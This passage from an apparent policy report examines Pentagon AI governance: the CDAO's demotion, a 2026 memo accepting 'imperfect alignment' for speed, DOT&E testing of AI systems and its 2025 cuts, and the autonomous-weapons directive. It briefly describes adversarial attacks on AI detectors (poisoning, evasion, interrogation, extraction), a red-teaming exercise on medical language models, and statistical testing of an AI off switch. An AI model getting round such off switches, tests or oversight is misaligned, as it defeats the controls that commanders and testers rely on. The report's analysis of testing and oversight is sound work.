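On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level, so that it reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO (2025) said the change would accelerate the department's adoption of AI. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the message to the force would be "This isn't a priority".

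Shanahan's worry looks wrong about AI in general, which has since become one of the department's top priorities. It fits the responsible AI work better, but the timing suggests that the reorganization didn't cause all of that work's problems. The council had stopped meeting months before the move and resumed the month it took place. The empty posts are easier to connect to the move, because CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them while the office was restructuring.

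Congress could settle the CDAO's place in the hierarchy by law. The Congressional Research Service cites as a precedent the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military and whose director must by statute report directly to the secretary. That precedent may be weaker than it looks, because Secretary Pete Hegseth "operationally aligned" the unit under Michael as well in the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*.

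### The strategy memo of January 9, 2026

Feinberg had given Michael 60 days to deliver an AI strategy, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Hegseth signed one on January 9, 2026, almost three months after the deadline. It was one of three coordinated memos that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In it, Hegseth calls for an "AI-first" force and starts seven projects with monthly progress reports (Department of War, 2026). One is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it). Another gives commercial AI models to the department's three million personnel.

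In the memo's best-known line, Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how well a system's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. On that reading, he was telling staff to tolerate some misbehavior in order to use AI systems sooner. Elsewhere in the memo, "aligned" means consistent with a policy, so he may partly have meant disagreement between offices. The memo contains no estimate of either risk and no exception for uses in which a mistake could kill someone.

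Several orders put this preference into practice:

- The CDAO must arrange with vendors to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
- Michael must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth named test and evaluation among the areas where he wanted to remove blockers.
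- The CDAO must measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Usage and mission impact will mainly determine which projects get more money and which ones end.

The Barrier Removal Board could in theory waive the five principles, the toolkit and the Pentagon's testing manuals for a given project, because they are all department policy. It can't waive a duty in a defense authorization act, which makes the difference between law and policy much more important. Michael oversees both the board and the CDAO, so the official responsible for removing obstacles to AI also supervises the staff whose job is to raise concerns about it.

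Hegseth also gave the CDAO authority to order any part of the department to release data to cleared users who have a valid purpose. An office that refuses must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. The responsible AI staff had no comparable power over unsafe systems.

### Whether the principles still apply

In the memo, Hegseth neither cancelled nor mentioned the five principles. He gave "Responsible AI" a new emphasis, under a heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". He told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. The CDAO had 90 days, until April 9, to set benchmarks for objectivity. By July 8, the department's acquisition chief had to start putting "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

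The principles seem to remain formally in force. GAO treated them and the Pathway as current guidance in October 2026. The CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, still online in mid-2026, asked offices whether they were using the toolkit effectively. Congress also requires the Pentagon's new framework for assessing AI models to cover "compliance with ethical principles".

It is less clear how much the five principles still matter. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, and CDAO officials told GAO that they planned to write new policy or adjust what they had. "Equitable" is probably the most vulnerable principle, because Hegseth rejected "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" in the same passage. "Governable" is easier to reconcile with the memo, since a contract that allows any lawful use doesn't stop engineers from building an off switch. Conflict is more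 likely when a team needs an extra month to check that the switch works.

It has also become harder for outsiders to see who is in charge of this work. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and on November 13 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name does not change the office's legal duties. But Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and its principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. An organization chart that the CDAO (2025) prepared in February 2025 had shown a deputy for acquisition and assurance. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's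 main AI software for command and battlefield intelligence.

### Speed and assurance

Supporters of the change think the Pentagon has been too slow to use AI. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael has argued the department historically deployed too little of it. Frontier models improve so quickly that a model which takes a year to approve is out of date when it arrives. Hegseth blamed slow security approvals, contracting, hiring and data sharing, as well as testing. Those complaints are plausible. If a better detector waits a year for approval, for example, analysts miss trucks it would have found.

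Rivalry with China has been part of the Pentagon's case for AI for years, including the case for Responsible AI, though Hegseth's memo refers only to "adversaries" and a "race". *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) quotes Hicks as saying that America would win the competition with China because of its values, "not in spite of" them. Johnson, then acting chief of Responsible AI, argued that commanders can make better use of a system when they have good grounds to trust it. So both sides want to adopt AI quickly, but they disagree about whether assurance gets in the way.

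Critics doubt that the new approach allows for enough care. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, suggested that the Pentagon might carry out the fiscal 2026 act's assessment framework with less attention to safety than the text implies. Basumallik and colleagues similarly contrasted the new approach with the act's section on AI security, in which Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawback of slower development against the benefit of lower risk. Hegseth seems to have settled that question in his memo before anyone has compared the two.

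The critics have the stronger argument about responsible AI in particular. Three people running a voluntary questionnaire are unlikely to be slowing approvals, and the council can't be delaying them because it doesn't meet. Speeding up security reviews and contracts may well be worthwhile, but the Pentagon could do that and still fill the seven empty posts. It has agreed to GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, though GAO lists no completion date for either.

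## How does the Pentagon test an AI system, and how much can a test prove?

Operational testers have more leverage over a program office than the responsible AI staff does, because Congress wrote the testers' role into law 35 years before it passed the first AI provisions described above.

### An independent tester

Congress created DOT&E in the defense authorization law of 1983. Members of both armed services committees wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the Senate had voted 91 to 5 for the idea (Senator Warren's office, 2026). According to the *Fact Sheet* from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Congress was responding to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

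The military services run most operational tests through their own test agencies, and they usually want the weapon to pass. DOT&E checks their work on the programs it oversees by approving test plans, observing tests and writing its own evaluation. Its director reports directly to the secretary of defense and to Congress. The director advises on testing but doesn't decide what the Pentagon buys, so a bad evaluation does not by itself cancel a program.

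DOT&E oversees only some programs. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a program can go on the oversight list for any of these reasons:

- It costs enough, or may come to cost enough, to count as a major program.
- Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it.
- It provides or enables a critical capability in combat, or changes an existing weapon in a militarily significant way.

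Using AI does not by itself put a program on DOT&E's oversight list, which contained 173 systems on September 30, 2025. A low-cost AI program can stay off the list unless it is important in combat or a senior official asks about it. The Pentagon's AI testing manual still applies to programs that are off the list, but the service's own testers can work without needing DOT&E's approval.

### From withheld images to retesting

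The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual is the main guide to operational tests of AI. Developmental testing has separate guidebooks, including one for autonomous systems that the Department of Defense (2025) finished in September 2025. Suppose the Army now wants to put its vehicle detector on a drone.

Test planners decide how much testing to do based on the risk to the mission and to users. A detector that sorts old footage for training courses presumably needs less testing than one that tells a gun crew where to aim.

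The program manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain an independent image set, which the testers withhold from the developer. But if the training images and the withheld images both show desert roads, a high score is weak evidence that the detector will work in forests. Under the manual, testers can measure how far the test images differ from the training images and how closely they match the places where the unit will operate. The set should also grow over time. All of this depends on guessing where the Army will fight next, and the manual calls for basing that guess on existing defense planning scenarios.

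Time of day, weather, terrain and camouflage change the camera's image. Four times of day, five kinds of weather, six terrains and three kinds of camouflage make 360 combinations, and few programs could afford to fly them all. Combinatorial testing is one of the manual's methods for choosing which to fly. In its common pairwise form, every pair of conditions, such as snow with netting or dusk with forest, must occur together at least once, which takes at least 30 flights instead of 360. Pairwise testing may still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. Testers use simulation for conditions too rare or dangerous to stage.

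The detector also has to work against an enemy who knows about it. Tests of its resistance to attack must cover four techniques. One is the data poisoning described earlier. Evasion means fooling the trained detector, perhaps with a painted pattern that makes a truck look like a shed. Interrogation means querying it to learn how it responds, and extraction means retrieving information from it, such as details of its training images. An enemy who captured a drone could try interrogation and extraction at leisure.

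Testers then have to find out what happens when analysts use the detector. They check whether analysts can predict what it will do, and notice and react when it goes wrong. A simple test would give one group of analysts the detector and another only the raw footage, then compare how many trucks each group finds. Workload, fatigue and frustration are harder to measure, and DOT&E says surveys are often the only way to evaluate them. The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements, which seems wise because people don't always judge their own fatigue accurately.

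The operational trial uses the whole system, including the drone, its radio link and the soldiers. Engineers often compress a model to fit on a small onboard computer, and the compressed version may make different mistakes, so testers should evaluate the version that will fly. They judge whether a unit equipped with the system can do its job ("effectiveness") and whether the system is dependable and usable enough for service ("suitability"). They also assess whether the system can survive an attack and, for weapons, how much damage it does. The test plan must show alignment with the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, and the manual refers testers to the voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit for details. A program that ignored the toolkit's questions may therefore have to answer some of them at this stage.

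Testing continues after fielding. Testers watch for data drift, a gradual change in the incoming data, such as when the leaves fall or the enemy buys a new type of truck. If performance drops, the program may need an automatic alert, a way to disengage the detector or a way to go back to an earlier version. The program manager must set criteria in advance for when a change requires a new test. Retraining is an obvious case, because even two training runs on the same images can produce different models.

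A team that worked through this list would learn a lot about its detector. But the methods are still developing, as the Pentagon's developmental testers acknowledge on the Department of Defense web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. The manual covers neither generative AI nor reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The procedures may soon change, because DOT&E plans to overhaul its testing manuals to fit Hegseth's faster approach to buying weapons.

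### How many trials does a low failure rate take?

Suppose the detector has an off switch, and the Army wants evidence that the switch almost always works. In each trial, an operator sends the off command during a simulated mission, and the detector either stops or doesn't. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the switch works once is 1 − p, and the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided the trials are independent.

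If the testers see no failures in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system's failure rate were higher than p, it would get through n trials without a failure less than 5 percent of the time, where n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a failure rate of 1 in 100, n is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure.

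| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. The team in the earlier example simulated 50 bad harvests to check that its detector paused. Even if the detector had paused in all 50, the bound would be 5.8 percent, so the team could not rule out a failure rate of 5 percent.

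The 95 percent means that a switch with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the switch's failure rate is below 1 in 100. To calculate that probability, testers would also have to state how likely they thought various failure rates were before the test.

A good system can also fail this test. A switch that fails once in 200 uses fails half as often as the Army allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but then they need 473 trials to support the same claim. They must choose the rule before they start, because the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding trials after each failure until the results look good enough.

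For measures such as recall, failures are common, and testers need to determine how precisely they know the rate. In the earlier example, the detector found 80 of 100 vehicles. The 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 71 to 87 percent, so the test can't establish that the detector meets a 75 percent requirement.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same, all of which are doubtful for military AI.

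The independence assumption is the easiest to violate without noticing. Suppose testers check 300 video frames for missed vehicles, 30 from each of ten drone flights. Frames from one flight share the same light, the same road and often the same truck. If all the frames from a flight succeed or fail together, the testers have only ten trials, and a test with no misses rules out only failure rates above 26 percent. Usually the frames from a flight are only partly correlated. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per flight and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.2, 300 frames provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to roughly 6.6 percent.

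A change in conditions can make a test result even less reliable. If only 29 of 299 successful trials took place at night, the testers have ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 100 for that mix of day and night, but only about 1 in 10 for night. Suppose instead that a detector misses 0.5 percent of vehicles by day and 10 percent by night. It misses 1.45 percent overall in a test with nine daytime images for every nighttime one, but the same detector misses 7.15 percent in a unit that does 70 percent of its work at night.

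Enemies make this worse because they don't choose conditions at random. If one paint pattern in a million fools the detector, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who finds it can paint every truck that way. The detector's failure rate in combat would then have little to do with its failure rate in the test. This is why the manual requires deliberate attacks as well as ordinary trials, though testers' failure to fool a system doesn't prove that an enemy would also fail.

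Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero when the software changes. If the Army retrained the detector every month and wanted the same evidence each time, it would need 3,588 clean trials a year. Testers can run fewer if they have good reason to think the update left a component alone. For example, if the off switch is a separate piece of ordinary code, they can check that nobody changed it. That argument is much harder to make about a retrained model, because any of its learned numbers may have changed. Rerunning old tests takes little effort and catches many new faults, but developers who see the results will gradually tune the detector to those tests.

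A computer can run 2,995 simulated trials overnight, but the results are only as good as the simulator. DOT&E says that live testing of every combat scenario is not feasible and that simulations therefore need rigorous checks against physical tests. In fiscal 2025 it rejected one test plan and one master plan, both because the programs had too few resources to validate their simulations. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programs had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated for operational tests.

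A test can therefore give strong evidence about a particular version of a system in conditions like those of the test, but the lowest failure rate it can establish depends on how many trials the program can run. For claims about very rare failures, most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as simple designs that engineers can analyze and safeguards that limit the damage when the AI is wrong.

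### What the Pentagon has published

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged 16 of 26 tests adequate, 6 partly adequate and 4 inadequate. The summary figures in its latest annual report do not separate AI-enabled systems from the rest. Reasons for the lower ratings included testing a version that did not represent the fielded one and fielding systems early without operational testing. Both problems seem likely to recur with AI software that changes every few weeks.

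| DOT&E's finding | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Little can be concluded from the changes from earlier years, because a score of 4 out of 11 systems is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 11 to 69 percent. A more informative figure is that DOT&E did not have enough data for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 system evaluations.

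DOT&E's annual reports on AI mostly describe its work to develop testing methods. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E listed "adequate assessment of operational and ethical performance" of AI-enabled systems as a goal. It had built a software platform where testers could try AI testing methods on example cases, and had held a workshop on whether troops trust autonomous systems. It was also looking into whether language models could speed up its evaluations. A year later it completed a report on testing whether AI systems survive attack, which the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for in report language. It also said the department needed more experts in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems.

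DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report describes one trial with language models, under a joint testing program that DOT&E manages. Two commands responsible for defending North America wanted to use the models to summarize documents. The project team drafted procedures for staff, watched them use a prototype, and then field-tested the procedures. The aim was to save time without making the summaries less accurate. DOT&E gave no accuracy figures in the report, so outsiders can't tell how well this went. The team mainly tested instructions for people, which may be the right place to start.

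The CDAO has published more about red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In January 2025 it announced the results of an exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran on language models in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. They looked at two proposed uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering questions as an advisory chatbot. They found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025).

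That is about four findings per participant. To calculate a failure rate, the CDAO would also need to count the harmless answers and use questions typical of real patients and doctors. The 800 findings were described as "potential," so it is unclear how many would have hurt anyone. The exercise was still useful because clinicians can recognize a dangerous omission in a patient summary that a software tester would miss, and the CDAO planned to use the work to build test datasets for later models. Those datasets will become less useful if model developers train on them.

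The 2023 National Academies study examined whether the Air Force Test Center had the capability and capacity to test AI rigorously. At the time, the Air Force was in the early stages of adopting modern AI. The study predates the current manual and guidebooks and is now mainly of historical interest. Like the annual reports, it dealt more with how to test AI than with what tests had found.

The public record therefore does not show whether the Pentagon's AI systems generally work. Classified reports may contain better evidence. For unclassified systems, DOT&E would help a great deal by marking which of its evaluations involved AI and publishing the number of trials.

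### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support within seven days and made Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, acting director. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. Its authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to GAO figures that Warren's office cites. According to the letter, its budget was cut by almost 80 percent.

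Hegseth said an internal review had found that DOT&E slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. According to the order, the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions". Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Quade later made the case more constructively in the annual report. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers often work separately, and Quade wants them to share data and test together from early in a program, when faults are cheaper to fix.

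Quade's idea is good, especially for software, but it doesn't obviously require a smaller DOT&E. Testers who join a program early have to follow it for longer. If they rely more on contractors' data, someone independent also needs to check how the contractors collected it.

Former senior defense officials told the magazine that the cuts might speed up fielding but could remove a critical independent check. The Warren letter quotes a former Trump official who doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law requires of the office.

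GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) mostly supports the critics. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle, and some had to oversee programs outside their expertise. The contractor that left, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had also managed the raw test data, so staff lost access to it for about two months. The cuts also eliminated the office's senior civilian executives, who had dealt with military leaders on more equal terms. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had not provided a justification for the reorganization or the analysis of its effects that Congress had required.

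For example, according to the annual report, DOT&E was too short of staff to observe a cyber assessment that testers carried out on the Pentagon's cloud office software in August 2025.

The shorter oversight list is weaker evidence. The list went from 265 programs to 173, but DOT&E says it merged some entries and removed others after checking them against its criteria. GAO also found several factors behind the reduction. One of the programs removed in 2025, a chemical agent detector, had largely finished its development. The share of adequate tests did not fall noticeably in fiscal 2025, but that year ended only four months after the order, and testers had probably planned most of the work before it.

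The problem may be more serious for programs on the middle tier, a faster acquisition route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026, only 15 of about 110 were on the oversight list, and GAO reported concerns that the services might be using this route to avoid operational tests. AI projects that use the middle tier could miss independent review without anyone deciding they don't need it.

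### What Congress did, and the fiscal 2027 request

Congress responded mainly through the fiscal 2026 act and the Senate report on it. In the report, members asked for the GAO review. Section 904 of the act requires the secretary to request enough money each year for DOT&E to fulfill its duties, and to provide resources for outside research centers to support the office.

The word "enough" is open to interpretation. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The budget tables in the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) are dated April 2026, about four months after section 904 became law. The request is not final, because Congress decides the funding. Still, it is hard to see how the request meets the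 requirement when GAO found that the staff were already overloaded, although the Pentagon could argue that a smaller office needs less money.

DOT&E's work also became harder for the public to follow. By July 31, 2026, the department had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. It called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to POGO, which published copies of the reports. On August 17, POGO found that the files were still on the department's site but no longer linked, so the removal can't have improved security much. The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report with no distribution limits. The August letter urged Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts.

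GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programs, and whether the director has enough authority over the office's own staffing. GAO also asked whether the Pentagon should have its own store of test data, so that ending a contract could not cut testers off from the data again. The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would give DOT&E additional work on autonomous weapons.

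## What must be shown before an autonomous weapon is developed or fielded?

Some autonomous weapons must pass a separate Pentagon review that, unlike a bad evaluation from DOT&E, can by itself stop a weapon. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023.

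The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though people often think it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

### Who selects the target

The directive's categories depend on what the operator decides, and have little to do with how sophisticated the software is.

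- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without any further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

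A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as a person decides which target to hit. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, if their crews use tactics that make it likely the missile will detect only the chosen target.

Suppose the Army installs its vehicle detector in a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it. If an operator picks out a column of enemy tanks on a screen and sends the munition after that column, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model inside a box five kilometers on each side, the weapon is autonomous, because the directive does not count a model of tank as a specific group. The aircraft, warhead and detector could be identical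 in both cases. A munition that offers both modes counts as autonomous.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It would probably not cover the Army's original detector either, which flagged trucks for analysts. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this boundary is out of date because software that combines sensor data and selects targets now performs much of a weapon's function. If such a program proposed 300 targets a day and an officer approved each in a few seconds, the missiles would still be semi-autonomous, even though the decisions that most need checking would be in the software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* makes a milder case for tightening the definitions, which people routinely confuse with one another.

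### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of use don't need the senior officials' approval:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

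Apart from the one for semi-autonomous weapons, the exemptions from senior review cover only "materiel" (equipment) targets. A supervised gun can therefore shoot down drones over a base without that review, but selecting attacking soldiers as targets would require it.

The loitering munition does not qualify for an exemption. Giving its operator an abort button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still be hunting tanks rather than defending something. If a weapon entered service under an exemption, commanders also need approval before using it in any other way.

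An exemption covers only the senior review. The directive still requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of its acquisition route or whether it is on DOT&E's oversight list. That should help with the middle-tier programs that GAO worried about, although when a weapon is not on the list, the service that wants it also runs its tests.

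The service also seems to make the initial decision about whether its weapon needs the senior review. It can ask a working group of officials from across the Pentagon for advice, and department guidance is supposed to require programs to document any exemption they rely on. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for more clarity about who makes this decision. The request is reasonable, since a program manager short on time has a reason to call a weapon semi-autonomous to avoid the review.

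### The two reviews

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise it | A demonstration with the real controls, tactics and training |
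| Failures and tampering | A design that keeps their likelihood and consequences low | Working safeguards, and monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, matched to the harm a mistaken attack could do | Results from realistic tests, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI ethics | Plans for following the Pentagon's five principles | Use consistent with the principles |
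| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

For a smaller program like the loitering munition, formal development begins after the preliminary design review, when engineers have settled the basic design. The Army could therefore do early research and build prototypes without approval.

For the first review, the Army must explain how a commander would control the weapon. The planning software might let the commander draw the box, choose the tank model and set a 40-minute limit. The munition must keep to limits on time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. An enemy who jams satellite navigation will often jam the radio link too, so the engineers can't count on the munition being able to reach the operator. They would probably need to design it to ditch harmlessly when it can no longer determine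 whether it is inside the box.

The Army must also show how the design and planned use account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. The detector might mistake a combine harvester for a tank, or find a real tank parked beside a bus. The engineers could require a high confidence score before an attack and forbid the munition from diving when it detects another vehicle within 50 meters. Both rules would prevent some attacks on real targets. The directive allows this trade-off. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not as making the weapon as safe as possible by never firing it.

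At this stage the reviewers mostly see designs and plans. By the second review the Army has a finished weapon and has to provide results. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. A good test would show operators 20 situations, ask them to predict what the munition will do in each, and then fly or simulate all 20. Operators who wrongly predict what it will do when a tank is near a village can't exercise much judgment over whether to launch it.

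The tests must assess the weapon's performance and reliability under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to fool it. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't specify those thresholds. Suppose the reviewers wanted evidence that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks would hit something other than a tank. By the calculation in the previous section, the Army would need 299 attacks without a mistake. If each munition cost $50,000 and could fly only once, those flights would cost about $15 million and cover only one mix of terrain and weather. The Army would probably run most of the trials in simulation, or fly a reusable aircraft without a warhead and record what it would have attacked.

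Safety reviews rarely require proof that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly, but the requirement makes sense for software. If the munition confuses harvesters with tanks, the Army should be able to fix that in days, and would then have to test the new version.

### Updates and waivers

The Army would have to repeat both reviews if it changed the munition enough. The changes listed in the directive include new algorithms, missions, environments and targets, as well as new enemy countermeasures. If enemy crews began welding metal cages onto their tanks and the Army retrained the detector to recognize the modified tanks, it would be changing the algorithm in response to a countermeasure. But it would need a new review only if the differences were substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval, and the directive has no measure of "substantial". A program that gets a broadly worded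 approval at the start will need fewer reviews later.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the approvals and the list of things the reviewers verify, but not the testing rules, which are in another part of the directive. On paper, a service that got a waiver for the munition would still have to test it, though three senior officials would no longer check that it had.

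### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", and Human Rights Watch, a critic of the policy, found that it did not radically change the original. The basic definitions and the two-stage review stayed the same. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required the same three officials to approve a weapon at both stages: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pentagon has since split the acquisition job in two, and the vice chairman now gives approval in place of the chairman.

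The 2023 text made the reviews more demanding. Weapons must now stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit. Reviewers must consider risks to non-targets, the five AI principles, monitoring after fielding and the ability to reprogram the weapon. The text also explains when a modified weapon needs a new review.

Other changes loosened the rules:

- The exemption for defensive weapons originally covered bases and vehicles with people in or on them. The Pentagon extended it to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A supervised gun guarding a robotic ship would have needed senior approval in 2012 and doesn't now.
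- Under the 2012 text, the deputy secretary could not waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still obliges the services to carry out legal reviews.
- The 2012 text required new testing for every new or revised "operating state", such as a search mode or an attack mode. In the 2023 text, this testing happens "as directed by" DOT&E. Programs must still check that any change has not weakened critical safety features.

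The change to retesting probably looked minor in 2023, when DOT&E had far more staff, but it matters more now that the office is struggling to cover its existing programs.

In 2012, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if they lost contact with the operator. The 2023 text omits this rule, but the senior review may serve as an equivalent, because a weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and so normally needs that review.

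The revision may have most affected how officials understood the process. Lawfare reported that some leaders in the department had treated the 2012 review as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems at all. The new version has a flow chart and the working group to help programs through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense that it made approval easier to get and added no major new limits. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that it is "not a policy of self-restraint."

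### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central standard in both versions of the directive is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also applies to semi-autonomous and exempt weapons. The better-known phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, complained that people kept attributing the phrase to the Pentagon.

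The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment in this sense means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It doesn't require manual control of the weapon. For the loitering munition, a commander could exercise that judgment before launch by studying the area, choosing the box and deciding that no civilians are likely to be there, and nobody would have to approve the final dive.

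The Pentagon chose this wording because different weapons need different kinds of human involvement. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and rejects a single level of human involvement for every context. The argument is most persuasive for ship defense. If ten missiles arrive within 30 seconds, a sailor who had to approve each shot would have three seconds per missile, and the ship would be safer if the sailor supervised the whole system and could stop it. Autonomous weapons are also supposed to work where an enemy has cut communications, and requiring a person to approve every attack would prevent them from attacking there at all.

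Putting a person in the loop also does not guarantee judgment. An officer who approves 300 targets a day is in the loop for each one, but may exercise less judgment than a commander who spends an hour planning a single launch.

*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate. One commander might study fresh footage of the box for an hour, while another might approve 50 launches at once using a map from last week. The directive doesn't settle whether the second commander's judgment is enough. The three reviewers decide that for each weapon, and because their decisions aren't public, outsiders can't work out the standard from past cases.

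I think that criticism is compatible with the Pentagon's argument.

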